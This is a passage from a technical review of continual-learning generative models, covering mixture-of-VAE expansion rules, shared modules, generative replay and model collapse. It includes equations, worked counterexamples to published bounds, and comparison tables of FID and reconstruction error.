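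In Ye and Bors's methods, how much a component forgets after a missed change depends on the memory. Only the current component trains, so if a second class arrives before the program freezes that component, only the stored images keep it from forgetting the first class. The adversarial method stores about 1,500 images and deletes the oldest first. After about 1,500 images of a new digit have arrived, the memory holds none of the previous digit, and the component can forget that digit as any single VAE would. Freezing the component after that would not recover what it had forgotten.

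False alarms also do harm, though less. These methods empty the memory at each expansion so that the new component learns different data. After a false alarm, the new component must start again on the same class with few images, while the frozen one can no longer improve.

### Gradual change

CURL and CN-DPM both cope well when classes change gradually. Rao and colleagues tested CURL by gradually increasing the share of each new digit. With snapshots taken before each expansion, accuracy was slightly higher than with abrupt changes (65% against 58%), and the model used more clusters (50 against 35). Lee and colleagues tested CN-DPM by mixing neighbouring parts of Split MNIST during transition periods. Its accuracy was 93.22%, almost the same as with sharp boundaries.

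In both experiments, the old and new digits were distinct kinds of image that overlapped in time. A gradual change in the appearance of a single kind of image would be harder to detect. Each new image would be only slightly unfamiliar, so CN-DPM would assign it to an existing component and train that component on it. The component could then move away from its original data without CN-DPM adding a new one.

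Testing for a change in average ELBO has a similar weakness, because the test compares each value only with the previous one. If the average falls by 5 at each of eight checks, it drops by 40 in total, but no single step exceeds a threshold of 30. Comparing the current component with frozen ones is safer in this respect, because the frozen components don't change, so small changes in the current one add up until the distance reaches the threshold.

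### Limits on growth

A mixture that never discards a component may keep growing as long as the stream brings new kinds of data. Lee and colleagues accept this growth as necessary for learning an indefinitely long sequence, but argue that it should at least be slow. They note that the number of components in a Dirichlet process mixture is typically at most of order $\alpha\log N$ after $N$ images.

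That bound is of little use for predicting how many components CN-DPM creates at the settings used, because the likelihoods of the images determined the number and the prior had hardly any influence. With $\alpha=e^{-400}$, the prior predicts a single component for any realistic stream, but CN-DPM created five. It created about 14 with $\alpha=e^{80}$, where the prior predicts a new component for almost every image.

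In Lee and colleagues' experiments on Split MNIST, the model's growth depended much more on the variety of the data than on the length of training. Training on each part for ten passes instead of one left the number of parameters unchanged. Going through the whole sequence of parts ten times raised it from 524,000 to 616,000, equivalent to about one extra component.

The Wasserstein Expansible VAE showed a similar pattern on Split MNIST. It added components often at first and less often later, which Ye and Bors attribute to similarities between the later digits and those it had already learned. Several of their methods also limit the rate of growth indirectly, because they consider adding a component only when the memory is full and empty the memory each time they add one. With a memory of 1,500 images and the 60,000 images of MNIST, this allows at most about 40 components.

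In their comparisons, Ye and Bors also impose a limit of 30 components. Their version of CN-DPM uses 30 components on every stream, including Split MNIST, where Lee and colleagues used 12. A limit bounds storage but gives up the main advantage of expansion, because once the mixture reaches it, the last component has to learn everything that follows, with the same risk of forgetting as a single VAE.

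Even a small component uses memory that could store real images. In the generative experiment of Lee and colleagues, 12 components had 970,000 parameters in total, or about 81,000 each. At four bytes per parameter, each component takes as much memory as about 400 MNIST images stored at one byte per pixel. Whether the component is more useful than those images depends on how well it represents its part of the data.

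Lee and colleagues also proposed removing redundant components. Their method calculates the log-likelihood of every image under each component, and if two components give very similar sets of values, it deletes the one with fewer images. In one test this reduced seven components to five and lowered accuracy from 87.07% to 86.01%. But this calculation uses the whole dataset, which a program learning from a stream no longer has, so the program would need a replay memory or images generated by the components. The growing teacher that Ye and Bors introduced in 2025 also prunes its components, and uses FID to decide when to add them.

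## Sharing modules between components

Freezing old components protects what they have learned, but completely separate VAEs in a mixture have to learn the same features repeatedly. Most handwritten digits consist of similar strokes, yet each new VAE has to learn to encode and draw them from scratch, using only the images in a small memory. Lee and colleagues pointed out that the components "redundantly learn common features", which makes the mixture larger than necessary, and that nothing learned from old data helps with new data.

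CN-DPM connects each new component's classifier and encoder to the features of the earlier components. Gradients from the new component stop at these connections, so training it cannot change the earlier components. Each component still has its own decoder. For Split MNIST classification, the first component has 64 units in each hidden layer and each later one adds only 16. With five components, sharing reduced the number of parameters from 839,000 to 524,000. Accuracy was 93.23% with sharing and 93.30% without it, so there is no evidence here that reusing old knowledge improved accuracy.

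The blocked gradients protect old components in CN-DPM from new ones. But the old components still learn slowly, and when their features change, the input to every newer component changes too.

### A shared base

Ye and Bors described a simpler design in 2022, as an option for the growing version of Online Cooperative Memorization. It splits both the encoder and the decoder into a base that all components share and a small part that belongs to component $i$:

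$$x \;\to\; f_S \;\to\; f_i \;\to\; z \;\to\; g_S \;\to\; g_i \;\to\; \hat x.$$

The encoder base $f_S$ turns the image into features, and the specific encoder $f_i$ turns the features into a distribution over codes. The decoder base $g_S$ turns a code into an intermediate representation, and the specific decoder $g_i$ turns that representation into the image. The program trains the two bases together with the first component and then freezes the bases. Once $f_i$ and $g_i$ are frozen too, later training cannot change what component $i$ does.

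The 2022 paper states that the shared modules train only for components after the first, "in order to avoid forgetting", but this would cause forgetting. The statement is probably a misprint, since Ye and Bors wrote in 2023 that the bases train only at the start.

The number of parameters saved by sharing depends on where the networks are split. A VAE for images of 784 pixels, with 100 latent dimensions and two hidden layers of 200 units in each network, has about 455,000 parameters. If the shared bases contain the first layers of the encoder and decoder, they hold 177,000 of these, and every further component adds 278,000. The saving is only 39% per component because the decoder's large output layer is in each component's specific part.

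### The Online Recursive VAE

In the Online Recursive VAE (2023), each new component also uses the specific encoders of all earlier components. Ye and Bors wanted old knowledge to help the model learn new data. They also expected a smaller model, because a component that adapts quickly should reduce the need to add more. To determine when to expand, the method compares the objective's value on the memory with its value on the new batch.

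Suppose the model is training its third component. The encoder base processes the image once, and three specific encoders turn the features into three distributions over codes, $Q_1$, $Q_2'$ and $Q_3'$. The model then combines them recursively:

$$Q_2=\pi_{12}Q_1+\pi_{22}Q_2',\qquad Q_3=\pi_{13}Q_1+\pi_{23}Q_2+\pi_{33}Q_3'.$$

The weights in each sum add up to 1. $Q_3$ includes $Q_1$ twice, once directly and once through $Q_2$. With equal weights, $Q_3$ is one half $Q_1$, one sixth $Q_2'$ and one third $Q_3'$. If the weights stay equal as the model grows, the first component's share remains one half, while the newest component's share falls to $1/K$. A tenth component would take half its codes from the encoder trained on the earliest data and a tenth from its own encoder.

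For decoding, the model draws one code from each of $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$ and passes all three through the decoder base. It adds up the results with a second set of weights,

$$x_S=a_{13}\,g_S(z_1)+a_{23}\,g_S(z_2)+a_{33}\,g_S(z_3),$$

and the third specific decoder turns $x_S$ into the reconstructed image.

Both sets of weights are learned. Each weight has a parameter $\zeta$, and a softmax turns these parameters into positive numbers that add up to 1:

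$$\pi_{i3}=\frac{e^{\zeta_{i3}}}{e^{\zeta_{13}}+e^{\zeta_{23}}+e^{\zeta_{33}}}.$$

If all three parameters are 0, each weight is 1/3. Raising the third parameter to 2 raises its weight to 0.79 and leaves 0.11 for each of the others. After each sample, a gradient step on the objective adjusts the parameters, and the new weights apply to the next sample. Ye and Bors call this an attention mechanism. By this formula, the weights depend only on $\zeta$, so at any point in training every image gets the same weights, whereas a transformer's attention weights depend on the input.

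Training the third component updates only its specific encoder and decoder and these six attention parameters. The model can therefore reduce the influence of an unhelpful old component without changing that component, but it can't remove the influence entirely because a softmax weight is never exactly zero.

The two ablations in the paper's main text vary the memory size and the expansion threshold. Neither compares the recursive model with a plain shared base, so they do not show how much the recursion or the learned weights contribute.

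### The objective and Theorem 1

For component $K$, the model maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_K=\mathbb{E}_{Q_K}[\log p(x|z)]-\sum_{i<K}\pi_{iK}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\|p)-\pi_{KK}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_K'\|p),$$

where $p$ without an argument is the prior over codes. This is the ordinary ELBO with the KL cost replaced by a weighted average. The older distributions are frozen, so their KL costs influence only the attention weights, by favouring components whose codes lie closer to the prior.

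Theorem 1 states that this objective is a lower bound on the log-likelihood and gives the exact gap:

$$\log p(x)-\mathcal{L}_K=\mathrm{KL}\big(Q_K\|p(z|x)\big)+\sum_{i<K}\pi_{iK}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\|Q_K)+\pi_{KK}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_K'\|Q_K).$$

The term $\mathrm{KL}(Q_K\|p(z|x))$ is the usual encoder error. The other terms measure how much the combined distributions differ from their mixture. Their sum is at most $\log K$, which is 1.1 for three components and 2.6 for 14, so averaging the KL divergences loosens the bound very little.

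The theorem concerns one component and one image, and it holds whether or not the model has forgotten anything. Ye and Bors acknowledge that it cannot measure how well the model generalises on a changing stream, and they use the Online ELBO for that.

The theorem also doesn't match the architecture. It assumes that the decoder receives a single code from $Q_K$, but the paper's decoder receives $K$ codes, all of which carry information about the image. If three independent codes each have a KL divergence of 20, a valid bound has to subtract about 60. With equal weights, the objective subtracts only 20, so it can exceed the log-likelihood it is supposed to bound.

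The extra codes could also make it harder to generate new images. During training, the three codes describe the same image. Three codes drawn independently from the prior would usually describe different images, so the specific decoder would have to make an image from a blend that did not occur in training.

### The Dynamic Expansion Graph Model

An earlier model from *Lifelong Generative Modelling Using Dynamic Expansion Graph Model* (Ye and Bors, 2021) shares modules only when new data resemble old data. It must be given the task boundaries during training, but not at test time.

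The graph model has two kinds of component. A basic node is a complete VAE with its own parameters. A specific node has only a small encoder and decoder of its own and uses the frozen bases of all the basic nodes. When a new task begins, the program takes 1,000 of the task's images and calculates for each basic node $i$ the difference $k_i$ between the node's best ELBO on its own task and its average ELBO on the new images. If the smallest difference exceeds a threshold, the program builds a basic node. Otherwise it builds a specific node. The pseudocode in Ye and Bors (2022), *Supplemental Material*, reverses this test, but the supplement's text agrees with the main paper.

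For a specific node, the new encoder processes the features from each encoder base in turn, and the program combines the resulting codes with weights $\pi_i$. The combined code goes through every decoder base. The program adds up the outputs with the same weights and passes the sum to the new decoder. With $K$ basic nodes, the weights simplify to

$$\pi_i=\frac{1}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{k_i}{k_1+\dots+k_K}\right).$$

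For three basic nodes with differences of 20, 60 and 120, the weights are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The nearest node gets the largest weight, but no weight can exceed $1/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of basic nodes. With four basic nodes, even one that fits the new data perfectly gets a weight of only 1/3. With a single basic node, the formula is undefined, although the weight should be 1. The learned weights of the 2023 model have neither problem.

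The training objective has the same form as the 2023 model's. All the decoder bases receive the same code, so the proof avoids the problem of multiple codes. But the proof assumes that each code comes from one randomly chosen encoder, whereas the pseudocode averages the encoders' codes. Suppose two encoders both output the standard Gaussian, which has a KL divergence of zero. The average of two independent draws has half the variance and a KL divergence of about 0.1 per latent dimension, or nearly 10 for the 100 dimensions that Ye and Bors use. The objective omits this divergence. Using the same random noise for every encoder would make the bound valid again.

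### BatchEnsemble VAEs

Wen, Tran and Ba proposed a much more economical form of sharing in *BatchEnsemble* (2020). Every member of an ensemble uses the same weight matrix $W$, multiplied element by element by a matrix built from two short vectors:

$$W_i=W\circ(r_i s_i^{\top}).$$

A layer with 200 inputs and 200 outputs has 40,000 shared weights, and each member adds only two vectors of 200 numbers, which rescale the layer's inputs and outputs. A member can therefore strengthen or suppress existing features but cannot learn a new pattern of connections.

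The starting values of the vectors matter. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compares two choices of starting values, random numbers around 1 and random signs, and gives each member its own normalisation layers. Members can also share a stream instead of dividing it between them. In *Continual Learning Beyond a Single Model* (2022), each example in a batch goes to a random member, so no member specialises in one part of the data.

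Ye and Bors adapted BatchEnsemble as a baseline for generative models by making each member a VAE. In the 2023 version, these VAEs share decoder parameters, and the model also trains on stored images.

### When the first data make a poor base

A frozen base keeps the features that suited the first data. If the encoder base maps two different images to the same features, the specific encoders that follow it can't tell them apart. Freezing the decoder base is less harmful because the specific decoder comes after it and can correct some of its errors.

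Ye and Bors tested this on six datasets in sequence, with known boundaries between them. The table gives the squared reconstruction error, where lower is better. Their variant of CN-DPM uses one base, which they froze after MNIST. RMNIST is an altered version of MNIST.

| Dataset, in order | Separate VAEs | CN-DPM variant | Graph model | BatchEnsemble VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 22.3 | 21.9 | 22.3 | 26.3 |
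| SVHN | 29.0 | 39.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| Fashion | 27.4 | 36.6 | 37.7 | 43.8 |
| Inverse Fashion | 27.4 | 38.4 | 35.6 | 45.9 |
| RMNIST | 22.1 | 25.3 | 20.2 | 27.9 |
| CIFAR10 | 608.1 | 892.1 | 615.3 | 994.4 |

Compared with using separate VAEs, sharing the base frozen after MNIST raised the error by 14% on RMNIST, by 34% to 40% on SVHN and the two Fashion datasets, and by 47% on CIFAR10. The increase was smallest for the data most like MNIST and largest for colour photographs. BatchEnsemble, which constrains its members the most, had the highest error on every dataset.

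The graph model avoided the loss on CIFAR10 by building a new basic node. It used specific nodes for the two Fashion datasets and RMNIST. On the Fashion datasets, its error was 38% and 30% higher than that of separate VAEs, but on RMNIST it was 9% lower. So reusing old features seems to have helped only when the new data closely resembled the old.

On a sequence of eight datasets, Ye and Bors found an average error of 393.8 for the graph model, 381.3 for separate VAEs and 575.0 for BatchEnsemble. On the four datasets where the graph model used specific nodes, it averaged 420 and separate VAEs 423, which seems to favor sharing because it needs fewer parameters. On the other four, both methods train an independent VAE and should perform alike, but the graph model averaged 367 and separate VAEs 339. That gap of 28 makes small differences elsewhere in the table hard to interpret.

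A poor base can also cancel the advantage of having several components. On Split MNIST in five parts, the CN-DPM variant had an average log-likelihood of −95.9, worse than the −93.6 of a single VAE that replayed generated images. The graph model scored −88.0, but it used four basic nodes and only one specific node for the five parts, so its score is closer to a result for separate VAEs than for sharing.

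The problem is likely to be worse on an unlabelled stream. The Online Recursive VAE can add its second component once its memory of 512 images is full, which takes eight batches. On Split MNIST in ten parts, the base may therefore have trained on only about 500 images of one digit. In a fully connected encoder, a pixel that is black in all of these images gives no gradient to the weights attached to it. If the digit is 0, many weights for the centre of the image would keep their random starting values, and a 1 is drawn mostly with those central pixels. Random features can preserve a good deal of information, so the model may still be able to learn the new digit, but those weights would contain nothing learned from old data. The recursive connections do not solve the problem, because every specific encoder uses the same base, whereas the graph model can build a new one.

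### Alternatives to freezing early

If the base keeps training, it can adapt to later data, but old components then receive different features from those they were trained on. CURL needs generative replay for this reason, and Ye and Bors argue that updating its shared network for a new task still harms old knowledge. *Shared and Private VAEs with Generative Replay for Continual Learning* (2021) combines one shared VAE of fixed size with a stored private VAE for each task. The private VAEs are protected from forgetting, but the shared one trains on every task, so it also needs some generated images of earlier tasks.

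Another option is to keep many small modules and choose a suitable combination for each task. *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors* (2020) does this for supervised learning, freezing each module after the task it was trained on. The model grows more slowly than the number of tasks if similar tasks share modules. Finding a suitable combination is difficult because even five candidate modules in each of four layers give 625 combinations. The two models by Ye and Bors avoid this search by using all the available modules at once and weighting their outputs.

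Ye and Bors also suggest taking the base from a VAE pretrained on a large dataset. This is sensible in practice, since such a base would have features for many kinds of image. However, the model then learns partly from shuffled data outside the stream, which may include the kinds of image that the stream is supposed to introduce. A fair comparison would give every competing method the same pretrained base. Pretraining does not guarantee an improvement either, as the version that Ye and Bors tested had worse reconstruction scores on both colour datasets.

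### Computing cost

With separate VAEs, training a new component takes about the same amount of computation however many came before it. In the Online Recursive VAE, training component $K$ requires running $K$ specific encoders and making $K$ passes through the decoder base for each image, although only one encoder is learning. The model also has to compare all its components at test time. With the 14 components it reached on Split MNIST, evaluating each one independently takes 105 runs of specific encoders per image. Storing the intermediate results reduces this to 14, about the same as for separate VAEs.

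Dependence on earlier components also makes them harder to remove. Deleting a redundant component from a mixture of separate VAEs does not affect the rest, but in the recursive model every later component uses the deleted component's codes. In the graph model, specific nodes depend only on basic nodes, so removing a specific node does not affect the others, and the computation needed to train a new one grows only with the number of basic nodes.

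## Regenerating past data with a trained generator

A model trained on past data can generate images like the old ones, and another model can train on those images. CURL and *Shared and Private VAEs with Generative Replay for Continual Learning* use this method, called generative replay, to protect the parts of a model that keep changing. Generative replay can also remove the need to store past images.

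A generator has two main advantages over a memory. It can produce as many different images as training needs, whereas a memory of 2,000 images can only repeat those 2,000. The system can also delete its real images once the generator has learned them. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017) argued in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* that this makes replay possible where privacy or limited access rules out keeping past data.

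Both advantages have limits. Generating more samples cannot recover anything the generator failed to learn, and training on them takes time. *Marginal Replay vs Conditional Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) points out that a system with a constant amount of time for each task can replay only a fixed number of samples, so it will still forget something, though not catastrophically. Deleting the original images does not guarantee privacy either, because a generator can memorise individual training images, especially if it had few to learn from, and someone may be able to recover them.

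### Deep Generative Replay

The system that Shin and colleagues proposed has two parts, a generator and a solver. The generator is a generative adversarial network (GAN), and the solver is a classifier. When a new task begins, a new generator trains on a mixture of real images from that task and images from the old generator, so it learns to produce both. The new solver trains on the same mixture, with the old solver supplying the labels for the generated images. If $r$ is the weight of the real data, the solver $S_i$ for task $i$ minimises

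$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[\ell(S_i(x),y)\big]+(1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G_{i-1}}\big[\ell(S_i(x'),S_{i-1}(x'))\big].$$

Here $D_i$ is the new task's data, $G_{i-1}$ is the old generator and $\ell$ is the classification loss. The choice of $r$ depends on how much the new task matters compared with the old ones. At the end of the task, the new pair replaces the old pair, so the system needs to keep only one generator between tasks.

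On MNIST split into five parts of two digits each, a solver trained with generative replay performed almost as well as one that replayed real past images. A solver without replay completely forgot the earlier digits. Replaying random noise labelled by the old solver did not help, so the new solver needed realistic images as well as the old solver's labels.

Shin and colleagues also trained five solvers in a row on the whole of MNIST, giving real images only to the first. Accuracy on real test images fell from 98.81% for the first to 98.56% for the fifth. The drop is very small, but classification accuracy can stay high even when a generator has lost much of the distribution $P(x)$. For example, if a generator stopped producing unusual 7s and made the rest look alike, a classifier could still learn to recognise most 7s from its images.

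They acknowledged that the method depends heavily on the quality of the generator, and they lost some accuracy when they split the SVHN house numbers by class. *GAN Memory with No Forgetting* (2020) states that continually training a good replay generator is challenging even for CIFAR10.

### Lifelong Generative Modeling

*Lifelong Generative Modeling* (Ramapuram, Gregorova and Kalousis, 2017) applies the same loop to VAEs, with the aim of training the generator itself. A teacher VAE holds what the system has learned so far, and a student VAE trains on images generated by the teacher and new real images. After $k$ earlier distributions, each training image is real with probability $1/(k+1)$, which gives every distribution an equal share. During the tenth digit of Split MNIST, for example, 10% of the images would be real. When the next distribution begins, the program discards the teacher,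 freezes the student as the new teacher and copies its weights into a new student.

When an ordinary VAE is the teacher, a code drawn from its prior may fall between two classes and decode to an image that belongs to neither. Classes whose codes lie far from the centre of the prior are also sampled too rarely, so the next student trains on too few examples of them and may forget them. Ramapuram and colleagues therefore divided the code into a discrete part, which selects a distribution, and a continuous part, which describes the variation within it. Sampling the discrete part evenly should give similar numbers of images from every distribution.

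The objective has two additional terms. One keeps the student's discrete codes for the teacher's images close to the teacher's own codes. The other limits the information in the continuous part, so that the model must also use the discrete part. In an MNIST test without the second term, the generated images were blurry for every digit except the last two.

When trained on Fashion one class at a time, the method generated better images than training with a penalty on changes to important weights. Its performance still declined slowly over the sequence, which Ramapuram and colleagues attribute mainly to poor VAE images that "compound upon each other".

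The method also needs a signal when the distribution changes, because it uses that signal to set the mixing ratio and replace the teacher. CURL, too, was much more accurate when it took its replay snapshots at the true boundaries between digits.

### How errors compound

Once a task is over, its real images are no longer available. The second model learns that task from images generated by the first, and the third from images generated by the second, so each new model learns from images one step further removed from the real ones.

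Unlimited samples do not prevent the errors from building up. Take a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder, one-dimensional data with variance $s^2$, and a Gaussian decoder with fixed variance $\tau^2$. At the optimum, the model's total variance equals that of the data, so the decoder's mean output has variance $s^2-\tau^2$ and the decoder noise supplies the rest. Programs commonly use the mean output as the generated image, because added pixel noise looks like grain. The next VAE then trains on data with variance $s^2-\tau^2$, and after $m$ rounds the variance is

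$$s^2-m\tau^2,$$

until it reaches zero and all the replayed images are identical. With $s^2=4$ and $\tau^2=\tfrac12$, this takes eight rounds, although every model has fitted its training data perfectly. Replaying the noise as well would preserve the variance here, but in photographs it would put grain where detail used to be. A deep VAE will not follow this formula exactly, but the example shows how a slight blur can grow into a loss of variety.

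### Theorem 3 and the earliest data

Ye and Bors extended their optimal-transport theory to repeated replay in Theorem 3 of the 2022 paper. Unlike most of that paper's theory, the theorem assumes that the task labels are known. For one task, let $P^{(s)}$ be the distribution of its images after $s$ rounds of replay. $P^{(0)}$ is the task's training data, and $P^{(-1)}$ is its test data. If the model has replayed the task $c$ times, the upper bound on its ELBO for the test data includes the term

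$$-\sum_{s=0}^{c}W\big(P^{(s-1)},P^{(s)}\big).$$

The first distance is the gap between test and training data, and each of the others is the change caused by one round of replay. When a single model learns ten tasks, it replays the first task nine times and never replays the last, so the sum contains ten distances for the first task and one for the last. Ye and Bors conclude that the model forgets early tasks more than recent ones. If every task has its own component, nothing is replayed and this source of forgetting disappears.

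The replays are counted correctly, but the bound in Theorem 3 does not prove the conclusion. It applies Theorem 2 once per round, so it repeats that theorem's mistake with squared distances, and every round also adds positive terms. Suppose that all of a task's images lie at one point, that each replay moves them by 1 in the same direction, and that the model generates only this task. After one replay, the generated images are at a distance of 1 from the real ones, so by Theorem 1 the ELBO is at most −1, ignoring the constant, while Theorem 3 gives an upper bound of 3. After nine replays, the distance is 9 and the two bounds are −81 and 1,131. The bound from Theorem 3 therefore rises as the images get worse.

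A sounder argument uses the ordinary Wasserstein distance, the square root of $W$, which does satisfy the triangle inequality. If each round moves the distribution by at most $\delta$, then $c$ rounds move it by at most $c\delta$. This bound is largest for the earliest data, but the actual damage may be smaller because errors from different rounds can partly cancel.

### Model collapse

The same loop occurs outside continual learning when developers train new models on text or images from older ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) uses the term model collapse for the decline of generative models as successive generations train on more generated data. Rare patterns disappear as common ones become more common. The errors come from finite samples, networks that cannot represent the distribution exactly, and imperfect training. A replay generator can reduce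 the sampling error by producing more images, but the other two errors remain.

Xie and Hu write the training data in round $t$ as the mixture

$$(1-\lambda_t)\,D_0+\lambda_t\,p_t,$$

where $D_0$ is the real distribution, $p_t$ is the model's distribution and $\lambda_t$ is the share of generated data. They report that enough real data in every round can keep the loop stable, but that collapse is inevitable without any. Generative replay also adds real images in every round, but those images belong to new classes. For a class that has ended, $\lambda_t$ is 1 from then on. The usual remedy is therefore unavailable unless the class returns or the system has stored some of its images.

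Xie and Hu attribute catastrophic forgetting to interference from new tasks and distinguish it from model collapse. Generative replay is exposed to both because it uses generated data to counter that interference. *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond* (2025) reports that generators in this situation failed to maintain their performance over repeated rounds.

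*Language Generation with Replay* (2026) proves a more favourable theoretical result for an idealised generator that must start producing valid new examples after seeing a fixed number of different ones. Mixing the generator's own earlier outputs into its input does not increase the number it needs. But the generator only has to produce valid examples it has not seen before, so it could succeed after losing most of the variety in the data, which would count as failure for a model of $P(x)$.

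### A growing teacher with one student

Errors stop compounding if the generators that supply replay images never train on generated images. *Continual Variational Autoencoder via Continual Generative Knowledge Distillation* (Ye and Bors, 2023) achieves this with a mixture of generators as the teacher and a separate VAE as the student. Each component of the teacher learns from real images in a short-term memory and is then frozen. The student trains on images from all the frozen components and on the recent real ones, and it never becomes a teacher. Old data therefore passes through only one generator before it reaches the student. In the linear example, the student's training data would lose $\tau^2$ of variance only once, however long the stream.

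The student also removes the need to choose a component for each test image, a step that Lee and colleagues called the main bottleneck of CN-DPM. At test time the system runs only one VAE, and all the data share one latent space. But the student has a fixed size and must learn all the past data, so a long enough stream may still exceed its capacity.

The 2023 paper uses VAEs or GANs as components. The journal version of November 2025 adds diffusion models. In both, the program puts each batch of 64 images into the memory, and deletes the oldest images when the memory reaches its limit, which is 5,000 in the main experiments. It then trains the newest component on the memory. Whenever the memory is full, the program compares it with images from each frozen component $G_j$ and expands the teacher if

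$$\min_j \mathrm{FID}(G_j,M)\ge\nu.$$

An expansion freezes the newest component, adds another and empties the memory.

This test needs at least one frozen component, so the program always freezes the first component and starts a second at step 100, after about 6,400 images. If the stream starts with all of MNIST, the images are still MNIST digits at that point, so the second component also learns MNIST at first.

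The test leaves out the component that is still training. When SVHN follows MNIST, the second component trains on a memory in which SVHN images gradually replace MNIST images. The program freezes this component only when the memory is far enough from the first component's images. If the FID depended only on the means of the features, it would grow with the square of the share of new images. The memory would reach a threshold at half the full distance when 71% of its images came from SVHN. The program might therefore freeze the second component after it has learned a mixture of both datasets, even though the first still holds the MNIST digits.

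In the ablation, lower values of the threshold $\nu$ tended to produce more components, but average FID changed little between thresholds of 130 and 180. The expansion rule relies on the Inception network, which brings in knowledge from ImageNet, and the experiments score results with the same measure that the rule uses. Ye and Bors also tried a rule without Inception, based on how much the student's ELBO differs between generated and stored images. On the six-dataset stream described below, the GAN teacher gave an average FID of 53.9 with 14 components under this rule, against 49.0 with 16 under the original. The method therefore works without the pretrained network, though the network may improve results.

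Diffusion models need too many steps per image for frequent checks of this kind, so each frozen diffusion component keeps a small set of real images, which the program compares with the memory. This saves computation but gives up the privacy advantage, because some original images remain in storage permanently.

With $c$ components, including the newest, the student minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{M}[-\mathcal{L}(x)]+\sum_{j=1}^{c-1}\mathbb{E}_{G_j}[-\mathcal{L}(x)],$$

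where $\mathcal{L}$ is the student's ELBO. The memory and every frozen component have equal weight. With 16 components, 15 out of 16 training images are generated. The weights also take no account of how much data each component represents. If three components have learned MNIST and only one has learned Fashion, the student sees three times as many digits as pictures of clothing.

To justify the method, Ye and Bors apply their discrepancy bound to the student, replacing the memory with a pool drawn equally from the memory and the generators. The resulting bound can guarantee good performance on past data when the pool resembles those data, but it has the same technical problems as the bound for a single VAE.

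### Pruning overlapping components

The teacher can become large and repetitive, so one version of the method removes components until a set number remains. The program generates 1,000 images from each component, encodes them with the student and calculates for each pair of components $a$ and $b$

$$Q(a,b)=\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{j=1}^{1000}\|z_{a,j}-z_{b,j}\|^2.$$

It selects the pair with the smallest value and deletes the component with the smaller total distance to the others. Another version uses a threshold instead of a fixed number to decide when to stop.

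The formula pairs the images arbitrarily, so $Q$ measures the spread of each component as well as the difference between the two. If the codes have means $m_a$ and $m_b$ and covariances $C_a$ and $C_b$, the expected value is

$$\|m_a-m_b\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}(C_a)+\mathrm{Tr}(C_b).$$

Two identical components whose one-dimensional codes each have variance 4 score 8, while two different components whose codes each have variance 1 and means 2 apart score 6. The program would therefore delete one of the different components before a duplicate. Subtracting the spread within each component would avoid this.

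Pruning nevertheless helped on the six-dataset stream. Reducing the GAN teacher from 16 components to seven lowered the average FID from 49.0 to 43.1. Nearly all the improvement came from Fashion, where FID fell from 101.9 to 69.8, possibly because redundant components had taken up too much of the student's training. Results were stable when the limit was five or more components and worse when it was lower. A suitable limit therefore depends on how varied the stream is, which can't be determined in advance without task labels.

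### Results on three streams

The first stream contains MNIST, SVHN, Fashion, Fashion with inverted pixel values, MNIST rotated by 180 degrees, and CIFAR10. The second divides each of these datasets into five parts with two classes each, making 30 parts. The third has celebrity faces from CelebA followed by 3D chairs.

The table gives the average FID of the generated images, with the number of components in brackets where there is more than one. The single VAE with replay is the method of Ramapuram and colleagues. The single GAN comes from an earlier teacher-student method by Ye and Bors, in which a VAE student learns from a GAN. Both methods were designed for streams with known boundaries, so a short-term memory was added to each. A student was added to CN-DPM for this comparison.

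| Method | Six datasets | Six datasets by class | CelebA, then chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no protection | 194.0 | 195.6 | 22.85 |
| Reservoir memory | 154.2 | 161.3 | 15.93 |
| Single VAE with replay | 131.3 | 130.9 | 16.71 |
| Single GAN with replay | 67.7 | 112.8 | 16.07 |
| CN-DPM | 104.8 (18) | 88.4 (18) | 15.82 (11) |
| Growing teacher, VAEs | 102.6 (11) | 97.5 (11) | 16.21 (5) |
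| Growing teacher, GANs | 49.0 (16) | 47.2 (11) | 14.68 (3) |
| Growing teacher, GANs, pruned | 43.1 (7) | 52.1 (7) | – |
| Growing teacher, diffusion | 42.0 (7) | – | 14.24 (3) |

The growing teacher had the lowest score on every stream only when it used GANs or diffusion models. With VAEs, it scored about the same as CN-DPM when the six datasets arrived whole and 9 points worse when they arrived by class, though it used fewer components in both cases. The FID rule therefore seems to reduce the number of components without clearly improving the images.

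Pruning raised the FID from 47.2 to 52.1 when the datasets arrived by class. Ye and Bors explain that more components can capture more of the categories.

### How much comes from the type of generator

Ye and Bors had already found in *Learning latent representations across multiple data domains using Lifelong VAEGAN* (2020) that a more capable generator better protects earlier tasks from being forgotten. Classification accuracy on those tasks was slightly lower with VAE replay than with GAN replay. The later results allow only a rough estimate of how much the generator matters compared with the growing teacher, because the single models are separate methods, not one-component versions of the teacher.

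On the six whole datasets, using GANs instead of VAEs lowered the average FID by 64 points for a single generator and by 54 for a growing teacher. Replacing the single generator with a growing teacher lowered it by 29 points for VAEs and 19 for GANs. The switch from VAEs to GANs thus accounts for about two-thirds to three-quarters of the 82-point difference between the single VAE and the growing GANs.

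The growing teacher matters more when the datasets arrive by class. It lowered the FID by 33 points with VAEs and by 66 with GANs. Changing from VAEs to GANs lowered it by 18 points for a single generator and by 50 for a growing teacher. With 30 parts instead of six, the single GAN's FID rose from 67.7 to 112.8, but the growing GAN teacher's hardly changed. This is what we would expect if a generator's errors compound when it repeatedly learns from its own images, and it is the best evidence in these experiments for keeping generators frozen.

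Frozen VAEs cannot forget, but they can still be poor sources of replay. With VAE components, the student's FID on MNIST was 122.9 when MNIST came first and 4.1 in another order where it came last. The student can generate good digits after training on recent real images, but the frozen VAEs' images were probably too poor to maintain that quality. With GAN components, the student's FID on MNIST was 11.6 with MNIST first.

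Some of the advantage of GANs is unrelated to forgetting. CIFAR10 was the last dataset in the main experiment, so its real images were still in the memory at the end. Even so, the student's FID on CIFAR10 was better with GAN components (68.6) than with VAE components (86.4).

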